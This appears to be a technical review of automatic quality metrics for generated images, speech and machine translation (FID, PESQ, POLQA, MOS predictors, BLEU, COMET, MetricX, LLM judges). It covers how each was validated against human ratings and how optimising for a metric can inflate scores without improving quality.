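A system that generates pictures from nothing, or from a written description, has no original to compare its output with. The most common metric for such systems has been the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It scores a large set of images, usually tens of thousands, rather than individual images.

To calculate it, one feeds a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-v3, a network that Google researchers trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Near its output, the network describes each image by 2,048 numbers, called features. One then calculates the average of the features in each set (μ) and their covariance matrix (Σ), which records how much each feature varies and which ones vary together:

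FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID is better, and it is zero when the two sets have the same averages and covariances.

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages of the real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images. A generator whose images have an average of 11 and a standard deviation of 2 has an FID of 1. So does a generator whose images have an average of 10 but a standard deviation of 1, which means they are too alike. Because FID combines quality and variety in one number, a poor score doesn't show which of them needs to improve.

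FID is a true distance between the sets of real and generated images only if their features follow a normal distribution. Suppose the values of one feature in real images are spread smoothly around an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 2. A generator that produced the value 8 half the time and 12 the other half would have the same average and standard deviation, so its FID would be zero even though the distributions differ. Small samples also inflate FID, so scores from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

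In its first tests, FID rose as Heusel and colleagues added more noise, blur and other damage to real images. This is good evidence that FID can detect gross faults or show whether a model is improving early in training, but weak evidence that it can rank two good generators built in different ways.

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models* (Stein et al., 2023) compared 17 metrics with human judgments of how realistic generated images looked, collected in what was then the largest human experiment on generative models. None of the metrics correlated strongly with the human judgments. People found the images from diffusion models the most realistic, but FID did not reflect this. Differences in the variety of images each model produced did not explain the discrepancy.

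Stein and colleagues traced part of the problem to the Inception network. A network can sort photographs into categories without using much of what makes a picture look real. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, 2023) had shown that selecting generated images so that the network assigns them to the same categories as the real ones can lower FID substantially without improving the pictures.

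Nothing has completely replaced FID. Stein and colleagues recommended keeping the formula but taking the features from DINOv2, a newer network trained on images without category labels, and many researchers now report this version. Jayasumana and colleagues (2024) changed both the features and the formula. Their metric, CMMD, uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It compares the average similarity of images within each set with the similarity between the sets, and doesn't require the features to be normally distributed. To compare finished text-to-image systems, public leaderboards have gone back to asking people to choose between two pictures made from the same description.

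## Telephone and speech quality: PESQ, its successors and systems trained to please them

The ITU took responsibility for checking whether its telephone speech metrics still worked as the technology changed, which no organisation did for image metrics such as SSIM and LPIPS. In 2001 it standardised Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ) and listed the conditions in which engineers had and had not tested it. It later replaced the metric. Researchers outside the telephone industry also adopted PESQ, mostly without the list, and some began to train systems to score well on it.

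### How PESQ works

PESQ is a full-reference metric. An engineer plays recorded speech into a telephone connection, records the output at the other end, and uses PESQ to compare it with the original. The ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), or Recommendation P.862, describes the method for narrow-band telephony, which carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz.

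PESQ first sets both recordings to the same level, filters them as a telephone handset would, and aligns them in time. Alignment is difficult because a packet network can delay one sentence more than the next. If the delay grows by 40 milliseconds during a pause, a listener will hardly notice, but a sample-by-sample comparison would show errors in everything after the pause. PESQ therefore finds the delay separately for each stretch of speech.

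Next, it cuts both recordings into overlapping frames of 32 milliseconds and measures the energy of each frame in several frequency bands. Like the ear's bands, these are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. A formula converts the energy to perceived loudness. The difference in loudness between the received speech and the original is the disturbance, and differences too small to hear next to the speech count as zero.

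PESQ adds up the disturbance in two ways. One total, D, counts missing and added sound alike. The other, A, counts mainly sound that the network added, because a new buzz or crackle bothers listeners more than a slight loss. Both give extra weight to short, severe faults. The raw score is:

raw score = 4.5 − 0.1 × D − 0.0309 × A

In 2003, the ITU added a formula that puts the raw score on the MOS scale:

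predicted MOS = 0.999 + 4 / (1 + e^(4.6607 − 1.4945 × raw score))

If D is 10 and A is 20, the raw score is 2.88 and the predicted MOS is 2.65. A perfect copy has a predicted MOS of 4.55 rather than 5, because some listeners give even a flawless recording a 4.

### A metric with a written scope

The ITU benchmarked PESQ in 1999 and 2000. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.935 with listeners' ratings, both in 22 experiments that the developers knew and in eight that they had not seen. The correlations were calculated from averages over many recordings made under the same network condition, and the ITU fitted a separate curve to each experiment. The results are therefore good evidence that PESQ could rank telephone connections, but not that it could predict their exact MOS.

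The recommendation lists the conditions in which PESQ had shown acceptable accuracy, including transmission errors, background noise at the speaker's end and most mobile codecs of the time. It rules out some uses, such as measuring echo or the effect of delay on a conversation, which a comparison of one-way recordings can't capture. It also lists conditions in which nobody had validated PESQ, including music, several people talking at once and the artefacts of noise-reduction software.

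The ITU later extended PESQ to wideband speech, with frequencies from 50 to 7,000 hertz. In 2018, more than a decade after publishing the extension, it announced that wideband PESQ had been scoring speech 0.8 points too low on average, because the program fed recordings into the loudness calculation at the wrong level. Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025), in *Navigating PESQ*, compared the corrected and uncorrected versions on a varied set of recordings. The scores correlated at 0.97 but differed by up to 1.3 points, so the error mattered little for ranking systems but a lot for certifying that a system reaches a fixed MOS. No publicly available program included the correction until Torcoli and colleagues released one.

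### Why POLQA followed

Telephone networks changed in ways that PESQ's designers had not planned for. Internet calling software began to stretch or squeeze speech slightly to hide late packets, which can misalign the two recordings PESQ compares in the middle of a word. New services also carried higher frequencies. The ITU held a competition for a successor between 2006 and 2010 and standardised the result in 2011 as Perceptual Objective Listening Quality Analysis (POLQA, Recommendation P.863). POLQA handles frequencies up to 14,000 hertz, and the ITU tested it on 11 languages and national varieties, in laboratories in the countries where they are spoken.

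POLQA also has a written scope, which excludes any use that nobody has assessed. Its data included codecs from mobile networks and broadcasting, but not formats for storing speech or the radio networks of the emergency services, so the ITU treats these as out of scope. An engineer who wants to use POLQA there first has to run a listening test, which is much safer than assuming that a good metric will also work in untested conditions.

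On 5 January 2024, the ITU deleted PESQ and its extensions as out of date and referred users to POLQA, whose current edition dates from 2018. The ITU's handling of PESQ shows how to manage a substitute for human judgment, with independent tests on unseen data, a published scope, and replacement when the technology changes. But the process was slow, and the ITU had no control over anyone outside the industry. Torcoli and colleagues found more than 4,600 Google Scholar results for 2024 that mentioned PESQ and just over 100 that mentioned POLQA. They credit PESQ's popularity mainly to the many free programs that calculate it, and partly to its solid performance on other kinds of audio. POLQA requires a commercial licence.

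### The PESQetarian

Speech enhancement software removes noise from speech, for example during a video call. Researchers commonly compare such systems by their PESQ scores on VoiceBank-DEMAND, a public set of clean speech mixed with noise, even though the ITU listed noise reduction among the uses for which PESQ had not been validated. In *The PESQetarian*, de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024) trained a system only to raise its PESQ score, to find out what would happen.

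A neural network learns from gradients, which measure how a small change in its output would change the score. PESQ includes steps that have no usable gradient, so de Oliveira and colleagues used a public approximation that has one. They trained the same network of about 30 million parameters in three ways. The first version minimised the squared error between its output and the clean speech. The second, the "PESQetarian", maximised PESQ. The third maximised both PESQ and distortion, to expose loopholes in the metric.

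The table compares the first two versions with the untreated recordings. DNSMOS predicts listeners' ratings without a reference recording, and the word error rate is the share of words that a speech recogniser got wrong.

| | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recordings | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

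A PESQ of 3.82 would have made the PESQetarian state of the art. De Oliveira and colleagues then asked ten audio experts to rate five versions of ten randomly chosen recordings from 0 to 100, without knowing which was which: the clean speech, the noisy speech and the output of each of the three systems. The experts preferred the system trained on squared error and rated the other two below the unprocessed noisy speech. The PESQetarian came last, probably because it added high-pitched artefacts. The test was small, but POLQA scores agreed with their ratings on the 56% of test recordings that were long enough for it.

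The third version put a very loud click at the start of each recording, which the researchers had to remove before the experts could hear anything else. They then tested the click alone by changing the first sample of each noisy recording to 666 and leaving all the noise in place. This raised the average PESQ score from 1.97 to 3.46, enough for fourth place on the public leaderboard in June 2024.

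The click works because PESQ estimates the level of a recording from its total energy. Suppose a three-second recording has 48,000 samples with a typical size of 0.05. Its energy is 48,000 × 0.05² = 120, and the click adds 666² = 443,556. PESQ's level estimate is therefore badly wrong for the rest of the recording, and it underestimates the disturbance. The click itself doesn't count, because it is on the very first sample and PESQ fades each frame in from zero. The trick doesn't follow the ITU's earlier recommendation to leave at least half a second of silence before the speech.

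De Oliveira and colleagues found that the click had almost no effect on their approximation of PESQ when they estimated the level in a different way. The modified version's scores still correlated with real PESQ at 0.973. This change would not have stopped the PESQetarian, which exploited other weaknesses.

They also adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings directly, without the network, in 25,000 small steps to raise the approximate PESQ score. Real PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. In some recordings, even real PESQ eventually began to fall while the approximate score kept rising, so by then the procedure was exploiting quirks of the program that computed the approximation.

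These experiments were deliberately extreme, and de Oliveira and colleagues note that another training run might exploit different loopholes or none. Most developers also combine PESQ with other training goals. But an ordinary comparison of systems gives some evidence of the same problem. Torcoli and colleagues calculated PESQ for a published listening test of enhancement systems, including one optimised for PESQ. The correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.28, compared with at least 0.73 in two other tests of enhanced speech. The tests differed in other ways, so the optimised system may not account for the whole gap. As with VMAF, PESQ's high correlation with ratings on ordinary material had not shown that raising the score would raise quality.

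### Predicting a MOS without the original

PESQ and POLQA need the clean original, which doesn't exist for speech generated from text. Developers of text-to-speech systems therefore rely on no-reference metrics that learn to predict the MOS. Most of these metrics are neural networks that learned the regularities of speech from large amounts of unlabelled audio and were then trained further on clips that people had rated.

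Microsoft built DNSMOS to evaluate noise suppression, but researchers now also use it on text-to-speech. UTMOS, from the University of Tokyo, was the most successful entry in the first VoiceMOS Challenge, a competition to predict listeners' ratings. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2022* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) describes a main test set with samples from 187 systems that generate speech or change a speaker's voice. Teams could train on ratings from the same listening test. The best system-level Spearman correlation was 0.939. In a second test, on Chinese text-to-speech, one team reached 0.979 with only 136 rated training samples from the listening test it had to predict.

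Correlations like these helped persuade researchers to report predicted scores in their papers, but they come from the easiest situation, in which the predictor's training and test data share the same listeners, instructions and range of systems. Huang (2025), in *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities*, points out that every listening test is its own context. A listening test of a developer's new voice would therefore be a new context, and the predictor has no ratings from it.

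### Ratings that did not exist yet

The 2023 challenge imitated the developer's position. For French text-to-speech and for converting one singer's voice into another's, the teams had to submit their predictions before the listening tests had finished. For noisy and enhanced Mandarin speech, they could train on ratings from an earlier test of similar material. Cooper, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2023*, report these system-level Spearman correlations:

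| Material | Best team | Average of all teams |
|---|---|---|
| French, main voice | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| French, second voice | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Singing | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Noisy and enhanced Mandarin | 0.95 | 0.63 |

Four different teams came first, and none did well on everything with a single model. Anyone choosing a predictor before seeing the ratings can therefore expect results closer to those in the right-hand column. UTMOS and SSL-MOS, both leading predictors from 2022, exceeded 0.5 on the main French voice but fell below 0.35 on the second, even though the language and task were the same. Cooper and colleagues noticed some reverberation in the recordings of the second voice, which may explain the difference. The predictors also tended to underrate natural French speech, which is worrying because they are meant to help judge how close a synthetic voice is to a human one.

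New languages are not always the obstacle. Singing had the highest average, although no team reported training on it. Whether a predictor will work is therefore difficult to guess from a description of the material, and a small listening test is a better guide.

### Telling good voices apart

Developers mostly need to compare their latest voice with other good ones. For the 2024 challenge, the organisers used new listening tests of only the highest-rated systems from the 2022 set. *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that SSL-MOS had a system-level correlation with the new ratings of 0.745 for the top 46 systems and 0.609 for the top 23. In 2022, its correlation across the full range of systems was 0.921.

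A narrower range lowers any correlation, but the predictions also missed the new average ratings of the 46 systems by about a point. Listeners who hear only good voices probably still spread their ratings over the scale, so a voice that once got a 4 may now get a 3. A predictor can't account for this from the audio alone, because the audio doesn't show which other voices the listeners will compare it with.

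One team did reach 0.943 on the top 46 systems and 0.952 on the top 23, so it was possible to rank the audio. But all the clips came from the 2022 data, and the teams had the original human ratings for it. The result shows how well a predictor can use old ratings to predict new ones of the same systems, which is of limited help in judging a voice nobody has rated.

Later studies suggest that the problem has worsened as voices have improved. *TTSDS2* (2025) compared metrics with listeners' ratings of 20 text-to-speech systems on four kinds of material, including noisy recordings and children's speech. DNSMOS reached correlations of only 0.31 to 0.57. The study's own metric averaged 0.67 across the four, so an automated metric could partly detect the differences between systems. *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis* (2025) found that UTMOS agreed closely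 with ratings from the VoiceMOS data it was trained on, but notably less with those from another collection.

On clean commercial voices, predictors do about as well as chance at choosing which of two systems' versions of a sentence listeners prefer, according to *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026). Listeners also disagree more as both versions get better, which lowers the ceiling that Pieper and Voran describe. But the predictors agreed with listeners less than listeners agreed with one another, so noise in the ratings is only part of the explanation. Developers trained the predictors to detect degradation, and these voices have very little of it. Some collections of speech were exceptions. The predictors still came close to the human ceiling on speech with obvious artefacts, so they remain useful for finding a broken system but not for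 choosing between two good ones.

*Beyond Naturalness* (2026) found that none of the predictors was significantly sensitive to mispronounced sounds, stress on the wrong syllable or pauses in the wrong place, all of which listeners reliably notice. Audio language models used as judges responded to different aspects of speech than the predictors did, but they did not reliably agree with people in every respect either.

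Using several predictors together may not make them safe to optimise. *The PESQetarian* mentions concurrent research that found systems exploiting DNSMOS much as others had exploited PESQ. *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality* (2026) adjusted enhanced speech to raise several predictors' scores at once, and the scores rose without a matching improvement for listeners. Other metrics revealed that the PESQetarian model was exploiting PESQ, because it had not been trained on them. If a developer trains on every available metric, none is left for an independent check.

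### Clean speech with the wrong words

Older telephone faults usually damaged sound quality and intelligibility together, but generative systems can produce clear speech that contains the wrong words. If a noisy recording, or the few bits that a low-rate neural codec transmits, don't contain enough information to identify a word, the system reconstructing the speech may substitute a different one. Generative image systems can similarly draw a sharp letter that was not in the original.

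*Are These Even Words?* (2025) tested whether metrics can detect this. It used noisy recordings and speech that a generative system had produced from silent video of people talking. Words such as "pat", "bat" and "mat" look almost the same on the lips, so the system can say the wrong words in a clear voice. The study used an automatic classifier to measure the share of wrong speech sounds, then correlated that share with various scores.

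| Score | Noisy recordings | Speech generated from silent video |
|---|---|---|
| Squim STOI, which predicts intelligibility | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| DistillMOS, which predicts MOS | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| UTMOSv2, the successor to UTMOS | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| SpeechGPT, a language model for speech | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| TWIST, a language model for speech | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Squim STOI and DistillMOS did well on noisy recordings, where more noise both sounds worse and hides more of the speech. They detected little on the generated speech, where sound quality and intelligibility were much less closely linked. The two language models did better there because they estimate how probable a sequence of speech sounds is, and gibberish is improbable. But they can miss errors that leave plausible English, such as an enhancement system changing "fifteen milligrams" to "fifty milligrams".

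To catch such an error, someone has to know what the speaker said. That is easy for text-to-speech, because the developer can compare the script with a speech recogniser's transcript. A real emergency call or a doctor's dictation may have no script, and the noisy recording may be the only evidence of the right words. Even with a script, the word error rate cannot replace a quality score, because the PESQetarian's output sounded terrible but had almost the same word error rate as the noisy recordings.

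An ordinary listening test could miss the error too, because listeners who rate only naturalness have no reason to mark down a fluent sentence that the speaker never said. Developers who care about the words therefore need a different human test, such as asking people to write down what they hear and comparing it with a reliable transcript.

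## Machine translation: two decades of testing metrics against translators

A sentence has many correct translations, whereas codecs and telephone networks are supposed to reproduce one original signal. A translation metric usually compares a system's output with only one correct translation, a reference written by a human translator. Researchers have tested such metrics against human ratings since 2002. The metrics have changed several times since then, and so has researchers' view of whose ratings to trust.

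### BLEU

In 2002, Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, a metric that compares a translation with a reference translation by counting the n-grams (sequences of n words) they share. For each n from one to four, BLEU calculates the precision pₙ, the share of the translation's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a rule known as clipping. If the reference contains "the" twice, the translation "the the the the" has a one-word precision of 2/4 instead of 4/4.

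A system could still get high precision by translating only the words it was sure of. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the length of the translation (c) and of the reference (r):

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the new budget on Friday".

| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BP | BLEU |
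|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee rejected the budget on Friday | 7/7 | 5/6 | 3/5 | 1/4 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| the committee approved the new budget on Friday | 7/8 | 5/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 1 | 0.59 |
| on Friday the panel voted down the new budget | 6/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 1 | 0 |

For the first translation, the four precisions multiply to 0.125, and the fourth root of that is 0.59. The translation is one word shorter than the reference, so a penalty of e^(1 − 8/7) = 0.87 lowers the score to 0.52. This translation reverses the committee's decision, but it scores higher than the correct paraphrase, which scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference.

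Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets rather than single sentences. They added up the matches over the test set before calculating the precisions and allowed several references for each sentence. The score still depends heavily on the references. In their test, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two.

The first validation of BLEU compared five sets of English translations of Chinese news, three from computer programs and two from people. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese, none of them professional translators, rated the translations from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. Those figures helped make BLEU the standard metric, but they come from only five data points. The translators ranged from a weak program to a native English speaker,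 so any metric that scored the human translations above the machine ones would have done well.

### Where BLEU went wrong

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn described two failures of BLEU in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). In a US government evaluation of Arabic–English translation, human judges ranked one entry first and BLEU ranked it sixth. English speakers had edited that entry's machine output, which improved it without bringing its wording much closer to the reference translations. In the second case, judges rated Systran, a commercial program that used hand-written grammar rules, above statistical systems with much higher BLEU scores.

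Callison-Burch and colleagues still thought BLEU suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems built in similar ways. Reiter reached a similar conclusion in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), which collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human ratings from 34 papers. The correlations supported using BLEU to check progress while developing a translation system, but not using it on single texts, on other tasks such as writing reports from data, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim.

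### How one bad system can produce a high correlation

Some of the correlations that had supported metrics were misleading. At the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), leading metrics had correlations with human ratings of up to 0.9 across all the systems compared, but some correlations were negative among the best four systems. Mathur and colleagues showed in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that a few outliers, usually very bad systems, can have a disproportionate effect on the correlation.

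In this invented example, a metric ranks four good systems in exactly the wrong order but recognises that a fifth is terrible.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 80 | 78 | 76 | 74 | 20 |
| Metric | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 10 |

The Pearson correlation across all five systems is 0.98, but without system E it is −1. The calculation multiplies each system's distance from the average human rating by its distance from the average metric score, then adds up the products. System E is so far from both averages that it contributes 784 of the total 970. The Spearman correlation across all five systems is zero. The metric orders only four of the ten pairs correctly, and all four include E.

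An ordinary outlier test can miss E because E inflates the standard deviation, which leaves its human rating only two standard deviations below the mean. Mathur and colleagues used the median instead, which one extreme value barely affects. The median rating is 76, and the median distance from it is 2. Multiplying that distance by 1.483 gives a unit comparable to a standard deviation. E is about 19 of these units from the median, well beyond their limit of 2.5.

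Removing outliers makes sense when choosing between good systems. But anyone who wants to flag broken translations automatically needs to know that the metric can detect E.

### The annual WMT test

WMT started as a workshop in 2006 and soon began to test metrics as well as translation systems. Every year, developers submit translations of new texts, people rate them, and the organisers use the ratings to test the metrics. This tests the metrics on new systems each time. VQEG, by contrast, tested television metrics years apart, so a metric could keep its reputation long after codecs had changed.

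Metric developers do not see the human ratings in advance. For the 2026 test, WMT26 (2026) released the translations on 23 July and accepted scores until 2 August. Developers could check that their files worked on a public leaderboard, but WMT26 calculated the leaderboard's figures from the output of a simple baseline, so developers could not use them to tune a metric to the human ratings. Other researchers contribute "challenge sets", collections of examples they expect metrics to get wrong.

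The organisers report two kinds of agreement. For systems, they have recently used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives a p-value for the claim that A is better than B, once from the human ratings and once from the metric's scores. The metric's credit for that pair is:

credit = 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

If the human p-value is 0.03 and the metric's is 0.10, the credit is 0.93. If the human p-value is 0.40 and the metric's is 0.01, the credit falls to 0.61. A metric therefore loses credit for showing a clear difference where the human ratings do not, even if it picks the right winner. The metric's system-level score is the average credit over all pairs.

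For single passages, which WMT calls segments, the organisers compare only translations of the same text. A metric is right if it puts two translations in the same order as the human rater, or calls a tie when the rater does. As in the ITU's method for video, the organisers count differences in a metric's scores below a chosen threshold as ties, and they use the threshold that gives each metric its best result.

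### Why experts replaced crowdworkers

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reported that a machine had matched human translators. It defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations. The evaluation followed the accepted WMT method, in which non-experts rated the translations.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli and colleagues report that professional translators preferred a professional human translation to the same system's output when they judged whole documents. Someone who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that the system has translated the same name differently in the next paragraph. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that the choice of raters, the amount of context and the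 way translators produce references can all affect the outcome. The finding of parity therefore depended partly on how the researchers had designed the evaluation.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues at Google then re-evaluated the best systems from WMT 2020. They gave professional translators the full documents and asked them to use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which is a procedure for human raters despite its name. The translator marks every error with its type and severity. The usual scoring subtracts one point for a minor error and five for a major one, so a passage with one major error and two minor ones gets −7.

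The experts ranked the systems very differently from the crowdworkers and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Some metrics built on language models agreed with the experts more closely than the crowdworkers did. Evaluating these metrics against crowd ratings penalized them wherever they were right and the crowd was wrong.

WMT made MQM the main criterion for testing metrics in 2021. Metrics trained on human ratings rose to the top of the rankings, and in 2022 the organisers put "Stop Using BLEU" in the title of their findings. But MQM raters also disagree with each other. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) cites pairwise agreement of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English, which was still better than other rating methods had achieved.

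MQM is also slow. For 14 of the 16 language pairs in 2025, WMT used a simpler method called error span annotation (ESA), in which raters mark errors without classifying them and then score the passage from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives labels for four points on this scale: "broken" at the bottom, "flawed" a third of the way up, "good" at two-thirds and "perfect" at the top.

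### COMET, MetricX and LLM judges

COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, uses a multilingual language model to turn the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers. A second network, trained on human ratings from earlier WMT tests, predicts a score from these numbers. COMET can therefore give credit for a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. CometKiwi is a version that needs only the source and the translation.

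MetricX is Google's equivalent. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 version, which is built on Gemma 3, an open language model. The team trained it first on non-expert ratings and then on a mixture of these and MQM scores. Because WMT25 used two rating methods, each training example also included a label for the kind of score to predict.

An LLM judge needs no training on human ratings. The WMT25 organisers gave 12 general-purpose language models the same prompt, modelled on ESA, and several teams entered more elaborate judges. The table shows Lavie and colleagues' average results for the 14 language pairs with human references. YiSi-1 uses a language model's representations of words to compare the meanings of those in the translation with those in the reference. chrF compares short sequences of characters.

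| Evaluator | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | similarity of word meanings | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | shared letter sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | shared word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | trained metric | 0.711 | 0.530 |
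| COMET-22 | trained metric | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | trained, sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi-22 | trained, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | trained, sees only the source | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The two Sentinel metrics are controls. Sentinel-src is given only the source text, so it assigns every translation of that text the same score. Its 0.509 is therefore roughly what a metric with no useful information gets at system level. Sentinel-cand is given only the translation, yet it beat CometKiwi, which also uses the source text, and it beat GPT-4.1 on single segments. A metric can apparently score fairly well by detecting clumsy writing.

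LLM judges were best at ranking systems but poor at ranking single passages. A likely reason is that they give many translations the same round-number score, which produces false ties on single passages but matters little when scores are averaged over hundreds of passages.

Surprisingly, BLEU beat the trained metrics COMET and MetricX, despite 20 years of criticism. Lavie and colleagues can't fully explain why. They had chosen difficult, paragraph-length texts and more varied languages than before, and trained metrics tend to do worse on material unlike their training data. Some of the translation systems had also been tuned to trained metrics.

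The quality of the references probably contributed too. Human raters ranked the reference above every machine translation for five language pairs, including English–Icelandic and English–Estonian, but around the middle or lower for three others, including English–Russian. The system-level scores of BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 were about 0.15 lower on average for the pairs with poor references, while that of GPT-4.1, which did not use references, was 0.03 lower. Several weaker LLM judges did better on those pairs. BLEU is therefore risky to use for a language unless people still translate into it much better than machines do.

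The same data show that a small difference in BLEU is weak evidence of a difference in human ratings. A difference of 0.87 points, on BLEU's usual scale of 0 to 100, was enough for 80% confidence that the BLEU scores differed significantly. Lavie and colleagues calculated that the difference had to be 3.0 points for the same confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference. Many papers have claimed progress based on a difference of about one point. LLM judges also need a margin, which was 6.1 points out of 100 for GPT-4.1.

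### References, names and the 2026 test

A full-reference metric treats the reference as correct, but that assumption is getting weaker. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT's expert MQM ratings. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024, when the English–Spanish reference ranked eighth of 15. Depending on the language pair, experts marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the reference passages.

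Kim and colleagues also deliberately put errors into references and checked whether a metric's score for the same translation fell, as it should. Metrics handled most kinds of error well but not wrong names, such as "Pablo Picasso" in place of another painter. With the wrong name in the reference, MetricX-24 gave the translation a higher score in 23% of cases and xCOMET, a newer version of COMET, in 27%. chrF did so in 98% of cases, which is hard to believe, since a wrong name should normally reduce the overlap with the translation. Some other change in the altered texts may explain that figure. The errors also reversed the ranking of up to 8 of 36 pairs of systems.

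WMT changed its references in 2026. According to WMT26, they are now machine translations that people have corrected, or translations that a program has generated and selected. This is cheaper and may remove some human mistakes. But a corrected machine translation keeps much of the machine's wording, so a metric like BLEU may give a higher score to the system that produced the draft.

The human criterion changed again. Raters now use contrastive ESA, in which they evaluate several translations of a text at once, and metric developers had hardly any ratings of this kind to work with. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe an LLM judge for a new WMT task, which is to find passages that contain no errors and can be released without a human check. They had to pick a cut-off score without knowing how strict the new raters would be, so they looked for a prompt whose accuracy on older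 data changed little when the cut-off moved, even if another prompt had slightly higher peak accuracy. This is a sensible precaution for anyone using an LLM judge when the human raters might become stricter, but it won't help if the new raters notice different errors.

The organisers presented the 2026 results in Budapest in late October. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists them under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". This is a marked improvement on 2025, when small general-purpose models such as Mistral 7B were among the worst judges, and it makes automatic evaluation much cheaper.

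### Choosing a translation with the metric that scores it

Developers can raise a system's score by training it on a metric, as they did with the PESQetarian in speech. Without such training, they can have the system produce 100 translations of a sentence and use a metric to choose one. In quality-estimation re-ranking, a metric that needs no reference scores each candidate, and the system returns the best. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, a full-reference metric compares each candidate with all the others as if they were references, and the system returns the one with the highest average score. This can improve a translation, because a mistake in one candidate is often missing from most of the others.

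It also makes the metric useless for measuring the improvement. Suppose a metric's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error. Among the candidate translations of a sentence, quality has a standard deviation of 3 points and the error one of 4, so the score has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, a gain of 12.5 points. The expected gain in quality is only 3² / 5² = 36% of that, or 4.5 points. The other 8 points are error, because picking the highest score favors candidates whose scores are too high.

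A different metric would measure the gain correctly if its errors were unrelated to those of the metric used to choose the translations. But many trained metrics are built on similar language models and trained on the same WMT ratings. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag found in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) that neural metrics overestimated the quality of translations even when these were chosen with a different neural metric. Human raters gave higher scores to translations chosen with several metrics together than to those chosen with one.

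The WMT25 results contain similar evidence. Lavie and colleagues recalculated system-level agreement using only translation systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned to metrics, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services.

| Evaluator | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
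| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 | +0.045 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | −0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |

COMET improved a lot but only matched BLEU, so tuning explains much, but not all, of its poor result in 2025. Sentinel-cand improved most, although it is a diagnostic tool that developers have little reason to optimise for. It uses the same underlying language model as COMET and was trained on similar ratings, which probably gave it similar weaknesses. Checking a COMET-tuned system with another metric of this family is therefore a poor substitute for human evaluation.

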